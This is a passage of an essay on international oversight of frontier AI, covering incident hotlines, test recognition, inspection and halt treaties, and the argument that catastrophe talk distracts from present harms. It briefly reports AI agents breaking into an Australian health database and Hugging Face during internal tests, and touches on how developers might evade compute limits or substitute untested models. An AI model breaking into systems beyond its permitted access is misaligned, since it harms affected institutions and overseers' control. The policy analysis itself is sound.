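States could also agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and promise to warn one another. Bengio told the Security Council that loss of control was a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar request and also asked for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share newly discovered weaknesses.

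On the day they spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The News International reported that Australia had learned of this only months afterwards. National reporting laws might not have helped, because they usually require a company to tell its own authorities. A developer that reports an incident to officials in New York within 72 hours has met its duty there, even if the damaged computers are in Canberra.

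The United States and China took a step in this direction when their presidents met in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The texts are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts still thought such steps important. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

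EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. More fundamentally, nobody can report an incident before recognising it. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the first alarm in June, so they would have had nothing to send through a hotline. Governments may also keep quiet because a report reveals what their country's models can do.

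Even so, incident reports are easier to justify than any other form of oversight except a panel. They cost little and would help against fraud and ordinary cyberattacks even if no catastrophe were coming. The case for them still depends on premise 4, that AI harms cross borders, and they would help against catastrophes only if smaller incidents gave some warning.

### Mutual recognition of tests

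Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. American and European medicines regulators already do something similar with factory inspections. Mutual recognition of AI tests would save developers time and let countries without their own testers use other countries' results.

Developers could seek out the most lenient tester. Suppose a strict institute catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and a lax one catches 50 per cent. If every member accepts results from both, a developer with a dangerous model can raise its chance of approval everywhere from 10 to 50 per cent by choosing the lax one. Members could guard against this by giving all the institutes the same model with a hidden flaw and recognising only those that find it.

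Mutual recognition of test results depends more on the quality of the tests than incident reporting does, because every country that accepts a wrong result repeats the mistake. It also requires a level of trust that rivals rarely have, so it seems more realistic among allies, at least at first.

### A framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) explains that such a treaty would set out principles and create institutions, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan wanted rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for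 companies. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

A framework convention usually leaves the difficult commitments for later. For example, states that joined the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer promised to cooperate and do research, and agreed to binding cuts only in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI develops quickly and exponentially. If the recent trend continues, in two years leading systems will be able to complete software tasks 11 to 64 times longer than they can now. Rules written for the systems that exist when a convention is signed could be obsolete before they take effect.

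Members may also neglect even modest duties. Finke notes that national plans under the Paris Agreement on climate change were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted theirs by September. A convention's value therefore depends on later agreements that nobody can guarantee. A convention is a sensible choice for someone who accepts premise 3, that states should act under uncertainty, and expects the danger to take a decade or more to arrive. If the danger arrives by 2030, a convention with no immediate limits would probably come too late.

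### Nuclear inspections and what AI inspectors could count

Supporters of an inspection agency often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Balakrishnan named it as a model, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Security Council that states must now regulate AI as they once regulated the atom.

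Inspections work fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be weighed. Inspectors could count some things for AI too, but those would be less reliable evidence.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Thousands of specialised chips |
| Other uses of the ingredient | Mainly electricity, research and medicine | Most commercial uses of AI |
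| Finished product | A physical object | A file that anyone who has it can copy |
| Amount needed over time | Changes little | Falls as training methods improve |

The comparison works best for chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that inspectors could keep track of chips because they are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are useful for frontier training only in large numbers. Inspectors could combine sales records, measurements of electricity use, whistleblowers' reports and short-notice visits. They would still have to determine how the chips were being used, since the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips, but until it exists they want inspectors to have continuing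 physical access.

The comparison is much weaker for finished models. An inspector can confirm that a country has 10,000 chips without learning whether it tested its latest model honestly. The agency would also need to know that the model a company submitted for testing was the one it later used. It could check this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested file with the file on the company's servers, but it would need access to those servers. Chatham House says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Counting chips may be easier to negotiate, although Scher and colleagues admit that the checks they propose could also leak sensitive information.

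Some international agreements are nearly impossible to verify. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that states could start with narrow agreements that everyone supports, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since the 1970s, however they are made, and has 189 parties but no inspectors. The United States and Russia accuse each other of violating it, and Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted past violations. A ban that mentioned AI would state an important principle, but it would be no easier to verify.

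Nuclear oversight has a mixed record, even though inspectors can measure physical material. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Finke attributes states' acceptance of intrusive inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war would be intolerable. According to one account, President John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments had also seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For an AI inspectorate to work, governments would need a similar belief about premises 1 and 2 without having seen a comparable disaster.

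### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, go much further than inspection. They drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that every other country would be under pressure to join. The main limits apply to the number of operations used to train a model and to the chips that perform them:

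- The coalition would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.
- Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.
- Members would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

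People could go on using existing AI models. But the upper limit on training new ones would be 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which California's law begins to apply. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit would allow.

A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips is so low and why the draft restricts research. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is too slow to be much use to someone cheating. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. After a little over four years of such progress, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²², and sixteen unmonitored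 chips could train it in about two weeks.

Scher and colleagues call the research ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative. They think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Enforcement looked more plausible in 2025. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and interviewing researchers will not reveal what an AI system is working on.

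The draft also assumes that a halt begins before anyone has built a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, members would have to control how people use existing models as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive. The models that broke into real computer systems in summer 2026 were not capable of causing a catastrophe, but they suggest that little time remains to adopt the simpler version of the treaty.

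A halt also has to cover almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would therefore restrict chip exports to outsiders, impose sanctions on those who kept going, and if necessary "disrupt" their work. The treaty could itself create a serious danger, because sabotaging another country's data centres could start a war.

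Another objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. At first only two governments would sit on the council that runs it, and members would centralise computing facilities and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a strong reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see no comparable danger to justify the new surveillance powers.

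A rough calculation shows how much harder a halt is to justify than shared testing. Take again a testing programme that costs $100 million and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe killing ten million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth its cost when the chance of the catastrophe is at least 0.001 per cent. Now suppose that a ten-year halt removes half the risk but costs the world $10 trillion in lost benefits, a little under 1 per cent of its output over the decade. The chance of the same catastrophe would have to be at least 20 per cent to justify the halt. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a chance of 0.025 per cent would be enough. The case for a halt, unlike the case for testing, therefore depends on the risk of human extinction or something close to it.

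The cost could also be much higher. If AI would otherwise have raised world output by a tenth, a ten-year halt would cost about $120 trillion, and the chance of extinction would have to be at least 0.3 per cent to justify it. The 2022 superforecasters put that chance at about 0.05 per cent a decade and the AI experts put it at 0.4 per cent, so the two groups would disagree about whether to stop. Both calculations assume that people use the ten years to make later systems safer; otherwise, a halt would mostly postpone the danger.

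### Ending a halt

Somebody would also have to decide when to lift the restrictions. Finke examined agreements on nuclear, biological and missile-defence weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and it could end. Most mainly set out how an unhappy member can leave.

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, and looks for conditions under which they could safely raise the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the time before it preparing to rush ahead when it arrived. A long period without AI incidents would be encouraging, but good behaviour by capped models is weak evidence about more powerful ones, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. A council of experts could judge more accurately, but some governments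 would probably reject decisions that went against them.

Because none of these conditions is good enough alone, Finke recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Any member could leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

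Under Finke's plan, a single large state could let the cap lapse by refusing to agree on anything. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause could greatly reduce the risk but might not be long enough, so they would lift the restrictions only after years of demonstrated success in making AI safe. Their plan would give more protection if governments signed it, but Finke's is easier to sign because it is easier to leave. Past withdrawals suggest that governments do use exit clauses. The United States withdrew from its missile-defence treaty with Moscow in 2002 and has twice decided to leave the Paris Agreement.

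### What governments and companies supported in autumn 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Most of the proposals that governments and companies endorsed that autumn are in the less binding half of the table.

The leaders' call, which Norway and Finland began, appeared on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. In the text published by Finland's president, the signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise, and they ask UN members to explore an international institution. Garekar describes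 the call as demanding binding oversight, but the word "mandatory" appears only in the request about testing, which doesn't specify who would enforce it.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United States or China, where most frontier models come from. France, Japan and the United Kingdom were not on the original list either.

On 23 September, France convened what the Center on International Cooperation calls the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new structures of global governance, the Associated Press reported. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the opposite view and promised to seek a single set of global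 standards when the United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and exclusive technological clubs, and called for more open-source models and public regulation of companies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Russia's representative said that states should decide for themselves how to keep AI under human control, according to Shang and Tan's Xinhua article *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

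The company heads asked for more than the American government was willing to give. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Both he and Amodei wanted common testing standards, and Amodei also wanted ways for states to verify what models can do. Neither asked the Council for a halt. The measures they requested would constrain their competitors as well as themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of their support comes from concern about safety.

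Six days later, the White House obtained its own promises from AI companies. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) describes the accord as morally binding, which suggests that it has no legal force. A promise to self-police also gives other countries no way to check whether the companies keep it.

France, Japan, the United Kingdom, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call of 9 November, a declaration that the Dutch government published. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". That promise is important because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

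A day later the French Center for AI Safety complained that the agreement was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion. The wording supports the complaint, since developers agree to help independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. A company could therefore comply without changing anything. The common framework could still be useful if a later agreement makes it compulsory.

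### Deadlock and sovereignty

Chatham House thinks proactive oversight is unlikely. American companies lead the field, so the United States could regulate them at home and has no incentive to accept international limits. China will not open its models to foreign inspectors, and other countries are too anxious about access to American or Chinese technology to insist on strict rules. On this view, serious oversight may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing has become worse than cooperating.

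The autumn's diplomacy partly supports this view. After the summer's break-ins, the United States and China agreed for the first time to warn each other of incidents, but they agreed to very little else. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Rivals have limited dangerous technology before. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences in 1972, giving up a possible military advantage, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals under detailed inspections, so hostility alone does not rule out verified limits. But AI is harder to count than missiles, and governments hope it will make their economies grow, which was not true of missiles. If a crisis creates an opening for agreement, governments will need a plan they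 can adopt quickly, which is a good reason to draft agreements that nobody would sign today. Relying on a crisis would be reckless, however, because one large enough to create that opening might be the catastrophe that oversight was supposed to prevent.

The American objection is about sovereignty as well as commercial advantage. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's admiring *Kratsios On AI*. He repeated the objection a year later, so the incidents in between did not change his position.

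Supporters of oversight can answer that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and usually keeps the right to leave. A country can also lose control without an agreement. Australia, for example, had no say in the tests during which an American company's agent got into the country's health database. Sovereignty is a serious objection to foreign inspectors or a compulsory halt, but a weak one to a panel that only publishes reports or a hotline that the United States helped to create.

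Kratsios also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At least some supporters of the mild measures do see them as first steps. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and working up to a complete halt. Governments could reassure sceptics by giving each agreement an expiry date and requiring a new vote before adding any powers.

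### Countries without frontier models

Most countries have no frontier developers and could end up under rules that others wrote. In Scher and colleagues' draft, their governments would have no seat on the executive council at first, but would face sanctions if they refused to take part. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members.

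Fu told the Security Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and not a game for rich countries. This principle suits China's interests, because its companies publish many of the leading open models. Open models give poorer countries access to AI but make oversight harder. A ban on publishing the weights would make oversight easier but leave those countries dependent on a few foreign companies.

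Poorer countries also have reasons to want oversight. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, urged the Council not to wait for a collapse before organising a common defence, and warned against both too much regulation and too little. Balakrishnan said that a lasting agreement must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models or the most money. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports President Macron's argument that every region should be able to audit the models it uses instead of depending on a handful of private companies.

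This would be expensive. Chatham House notes that the United Kingdom gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, more than many governments could spend, and says leading laboratories spend more than that in a week. Countries could share the cost by setting up regional testing centres. They could also bargain for benefits in return for accepting the rules, as states without nuclear weapons did when they secured a promise of help with civilian nuclear power in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to computing facilities for permitted uses, which could matter more to many governments than reducing a distant risk of catastrophe.

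## Whether concern about future catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Premise 6 is that international oversight is worth what must be given up for it. Shared testing would need little money by a government's standards, so most of the dispute is about a loss that no budget records. According to the *distraction argument*, concern about future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the damage AI already does. If that is true, someone refused a loan by a biased algorithm gets less help because of efforts to prevent a disaster that may never happen. This loss is part of *C* in the expected-value calculation, so if it is large enough, oversight could be not worthwhile even if the danger is real and the tests work.

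### The critics' case

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of the complaint. In June 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of extinction a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies, and questioned the credibility of those who had switched from praising AI to warning about it. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that concentrating on it "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

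The June 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that if governments believe AI is all-powerful, they will compete to own it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It added that doomsday talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation.

In Business Insider's *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today, professor says* (January 2026), the physicist Tobias Osborne of Leibniz University Hannover argues that companies which present themselves as guardians against catastrophe get treated "like national-security actors rather than product vendors". They thus escape ordinary liability, he argues, while they copy artists' work without consent, build energy-intensive data centres and exploit the low-paid workers who label training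 data. Osborne wants governments to apply existing product liability law to AI. He also thinks that physical limits such as energy rule out a runaway intelligence explosion, but that argument doesn't apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face six months later, because they did so without one.

None of these critics explains in much detail how attention moves from one problem to another. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues come closest in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders must choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can fix on one subject. Making extinction a global priority would therefore take away from work on privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They would let research on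 existential risk continue, but with lower priority than better-documented problems.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues restate the popular versions as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their bills on possible future AI.
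2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

It follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of catastrophe explains the surge in AI investment or diverts attention from present harms. They accept that funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have dominated policy debates in many other industries too, usually by playing dangers down. There is also little sign that AI companies consistently direct discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024,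 its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company withdrew the feature. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Against premise 2, they argue that attention is not a fixed quantity. Concern about an extreme risk can lead people to examine the many smaller problems that might contribute to it. They accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless. Overall, they find the argument "largely unsupported".

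Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Several of the paper's objections also amount to saying that nobody has demonstrated a causal link, which leaves the question open. The example of Newsom's veto is out of date, because California passed a different law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, the following year. Still, California has legislated on deepfakes as well as catastrophic risk, so concern about catastrophe does not seem to have distracted its lawmakers from present harms.

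The formal version also leaves out the critics' point that capacity is finite, which is the hardest part of their case to dismiss. That point could hold even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere and no company gains from the warnings.

Whether shifting attention away from present harms is a distraction depends on where the attention goes. A fire crew that leaves a burning shed to deal with a gas leak has made a good decision if the leak is real. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe will therefore disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they agree on where the time and money went. Evidence can help with the narrower question of whether present harms have lost public concern, research money, legislative time or influence over how society defines the problem, and the answer could be different for each.

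### Public concern

The best evidence is about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

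Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, depending on their group. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

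The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower the ratings for present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
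|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

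The p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would appear to succeed by luck. Only one result in the table has a p-value below 0.05, and it suggests the opposite of distraction, since participants in February thought AI more capable of present harms after reading about extinction.

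The fall of 0.42 points in May is the one result that favours the critics, and it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. A range calculated from the June p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May but not a small one. The experiments also differed in that participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in May and all of them in June.

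The five headlines were a mild treatment. They moved opinion on existential risk, their own subject, by only about a quarter of a point, so any side effect on other worries would probably be smaller and hard to detect. Years of news coverage might have a larger effect. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, although they were supposed to assume that each had occurred. Human extinction should score higher than biased software, so some participants may not have taken the question literally.

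Another limitation is that rating scales let people say they are worried about everything at once. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) instead made people choose between messages. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time.

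Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, and the theme of children also scored well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The result suggests that extinction attracts less public attention than the other themes, but it does not show whether one worry displaces another.

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand protection against AI's most severe risks, including extinction. They advise campaigners to pursue that goal by talking about jobs and children. If campaigners do, concern about catastrophe would lead to more discussion of some present harms. Other present harms might not get more attention. Inequality, the theme closest to the biased decisions that many critics care about, was among the themes people more often found least persuasive.

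Search data from outside these experiments are harder to interpret. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by someone who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to those worried about present harms. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches about copyright fell by the same amount. These figures measure the effect of existential worries only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and the analyst admitted that this was unlikely.

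All of this evidence predates the incidents of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 September that anxiety about AI had reached "all-time highs" after the Hugging Face break-in. Concern about catastrophe may now take more attention from present harms than it did when Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments, because people have a real event to picture.

### Research money

The 2023 analysis also looked at grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. The annual amount rose from about $114,000 to about $443,000. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

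These figures make it very unlikely that funders abandoned such work as soon as extinction became a popular subject. They do not show what the same groups would have received otherwise, because funding for almost everything connected with AI was growing. Suppose total funding for AI's social problems grows from $100 million to $300 million while the share for present harms falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Funding for organisations working on those harms would rise from $60 million to $90 million, but it would have reached $180 million if their share had not changed.

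Grants from two or three foundations are also weak evidence of how governments spend public money. Nobody knows how much of the £100 million that the United Kingdom gave its AI Safety Institute would otherwise have gone to regulators who deal with discrimination or fraud. Critics who claim it would have gone there need evidence, as do supporters who assume it was all new money.

### Legislative time

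The experiments on public concern cannot show what happens in a legislature. A person can worry about two things without giving up either, but a committee has a limited number of days. A committee might spend ten days a year on AI, all on present harms. If warnings of extinction led it to add four days but spend six on catastrophe, present harms would get eight. If it added eight days and still spent six on catastrophe, they would get twelve. Its members might care about present harms equally in both cases. Present harms lose time only if the new concern takes up more days than it adds.

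Public opinion may also have little influence on such choices. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They cite research showing that when the public ranks an issue low, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. Distraction among a few hundred officials could therefore matter more than distraction among millions of voters, and an experiment with volunteers would not detect distraction among officials. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

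The record of laws and orders is mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the extinction statement, and Swoboda and colleagues note that it covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Kayser-Bril (2026) gives a less reassuring account of Europe in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, reporting that European Commission and American government documents from before 2023 listed only proven harms as AI risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

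The order of events fits the distraction argument but does not prove it. Fear of falling behind the United States and China could also explain the pressure to weaken the Act, and the version that the EU adopted in 2024 covers hiring software as well as systemic risk. Some legislators have also resisted any shift of attention away from present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Its committee thought catastrophe less likely but impossible to rule out.

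Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who co-wrote one of the 2023 replies to the extinction statement, has changed his mind. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had reached this view more than a year earlier. In an explanation quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he distinguishes distraction among individuals from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks neither has happened. He says that since Biden's order, people worried about ethics and people worried about safety have often benefited from each other's work, despite being unwilling to cooperate. Narayanan remains sceptical of catastrophic forecasts, so he has no obvious reason to concede the point, but he is giving his judgement rather than reporting a measurement.

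The same essay describes crowding out in the opposite direction. It argues that concerns about AI ethics had made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that it was hard to get officials to listen to warnings about extinction, although they were very willing to engage once someone had the chance to explain. If each side thinks the other is using up its political goodwill, at least one of them is probably overestimating the effect.

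### Who defines the problem

Efforts to address present harms could keep their public support, money and legislative time while the people who suffer from those harms lose influence over how governments understand AI. *Nature* makes a similar complaint about executives and technologists. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a blog post scornful of the *Nature* editorial, quotes its demand that consultations include researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of communities at particular risk. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists also object to technology leaders monopolising the global debate.

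Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the extinction statement. This answers the charge that company executives spoke alone, but it is a weaker answer to *Nature*, because a computer science professor and a chief executive may both know little about how a benefits office uses an algorithm.

The agenda at Bletchley gives the critics some support. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international processes were better suited to those issues. An international meeting may reasonably concentrate on dangers that cross borders, but this does little to help a country that has no effective process of its own for dealing with biased systems.

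Critics concerned with poorer countries make this point more sharply. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that framing AI risk as existential reflects the fears of wealthy parties in the global North, and points to misinformation campaigns that had already taken place in Kenya. It says governments should not ignore existential risk, but asks whose livelihood is at stake when they rank it first. The *Position Paper* from Berlin-based AlgorithmWatch similarly accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives.

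This version of the distraction argument is the most persuasive but also the hardest to measure. The remedy would be to change who takes part, which is compatible with international oversight. The UN's scientific panel shows that a body can warn of catastrophic outcomes and still devote most of its report to other subjects.

Osborne's claim about national-security actors fits recent American politics less well. If fear of catastrophe were the main reason for leniency, the governments that fear it most should be the most lenient. In 2026, President Trump rejected warnings of catastrophe and calls for more regulation, saying that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI. He spared the companies from further regulation because of competition with China, a reason that does not depend on believing AI could cause extinction.

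### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Many critics suspect that AI companies benefit from the warnings. Kayser-Bril compares them with American cigarette makers, who met in New York in 1953 and agreed to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies avoid regulation in a different way, by talking so much about future dangers that present harms look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. None of the executives who signed the March 2023 call for a pause followed it. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned the strategy at a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that the companies saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

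In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses executives of also wanting to "scare lawmakers into passing regulation they get to write". The accusation that warnings bring about rules that hurt smaller or foreign competitors is different from the accusation that warnings advertise a product and help companies avoid rules. A company could want both outcomes, through light rules with high costs of entry, but evidence for one accusation is not evidence for the other.

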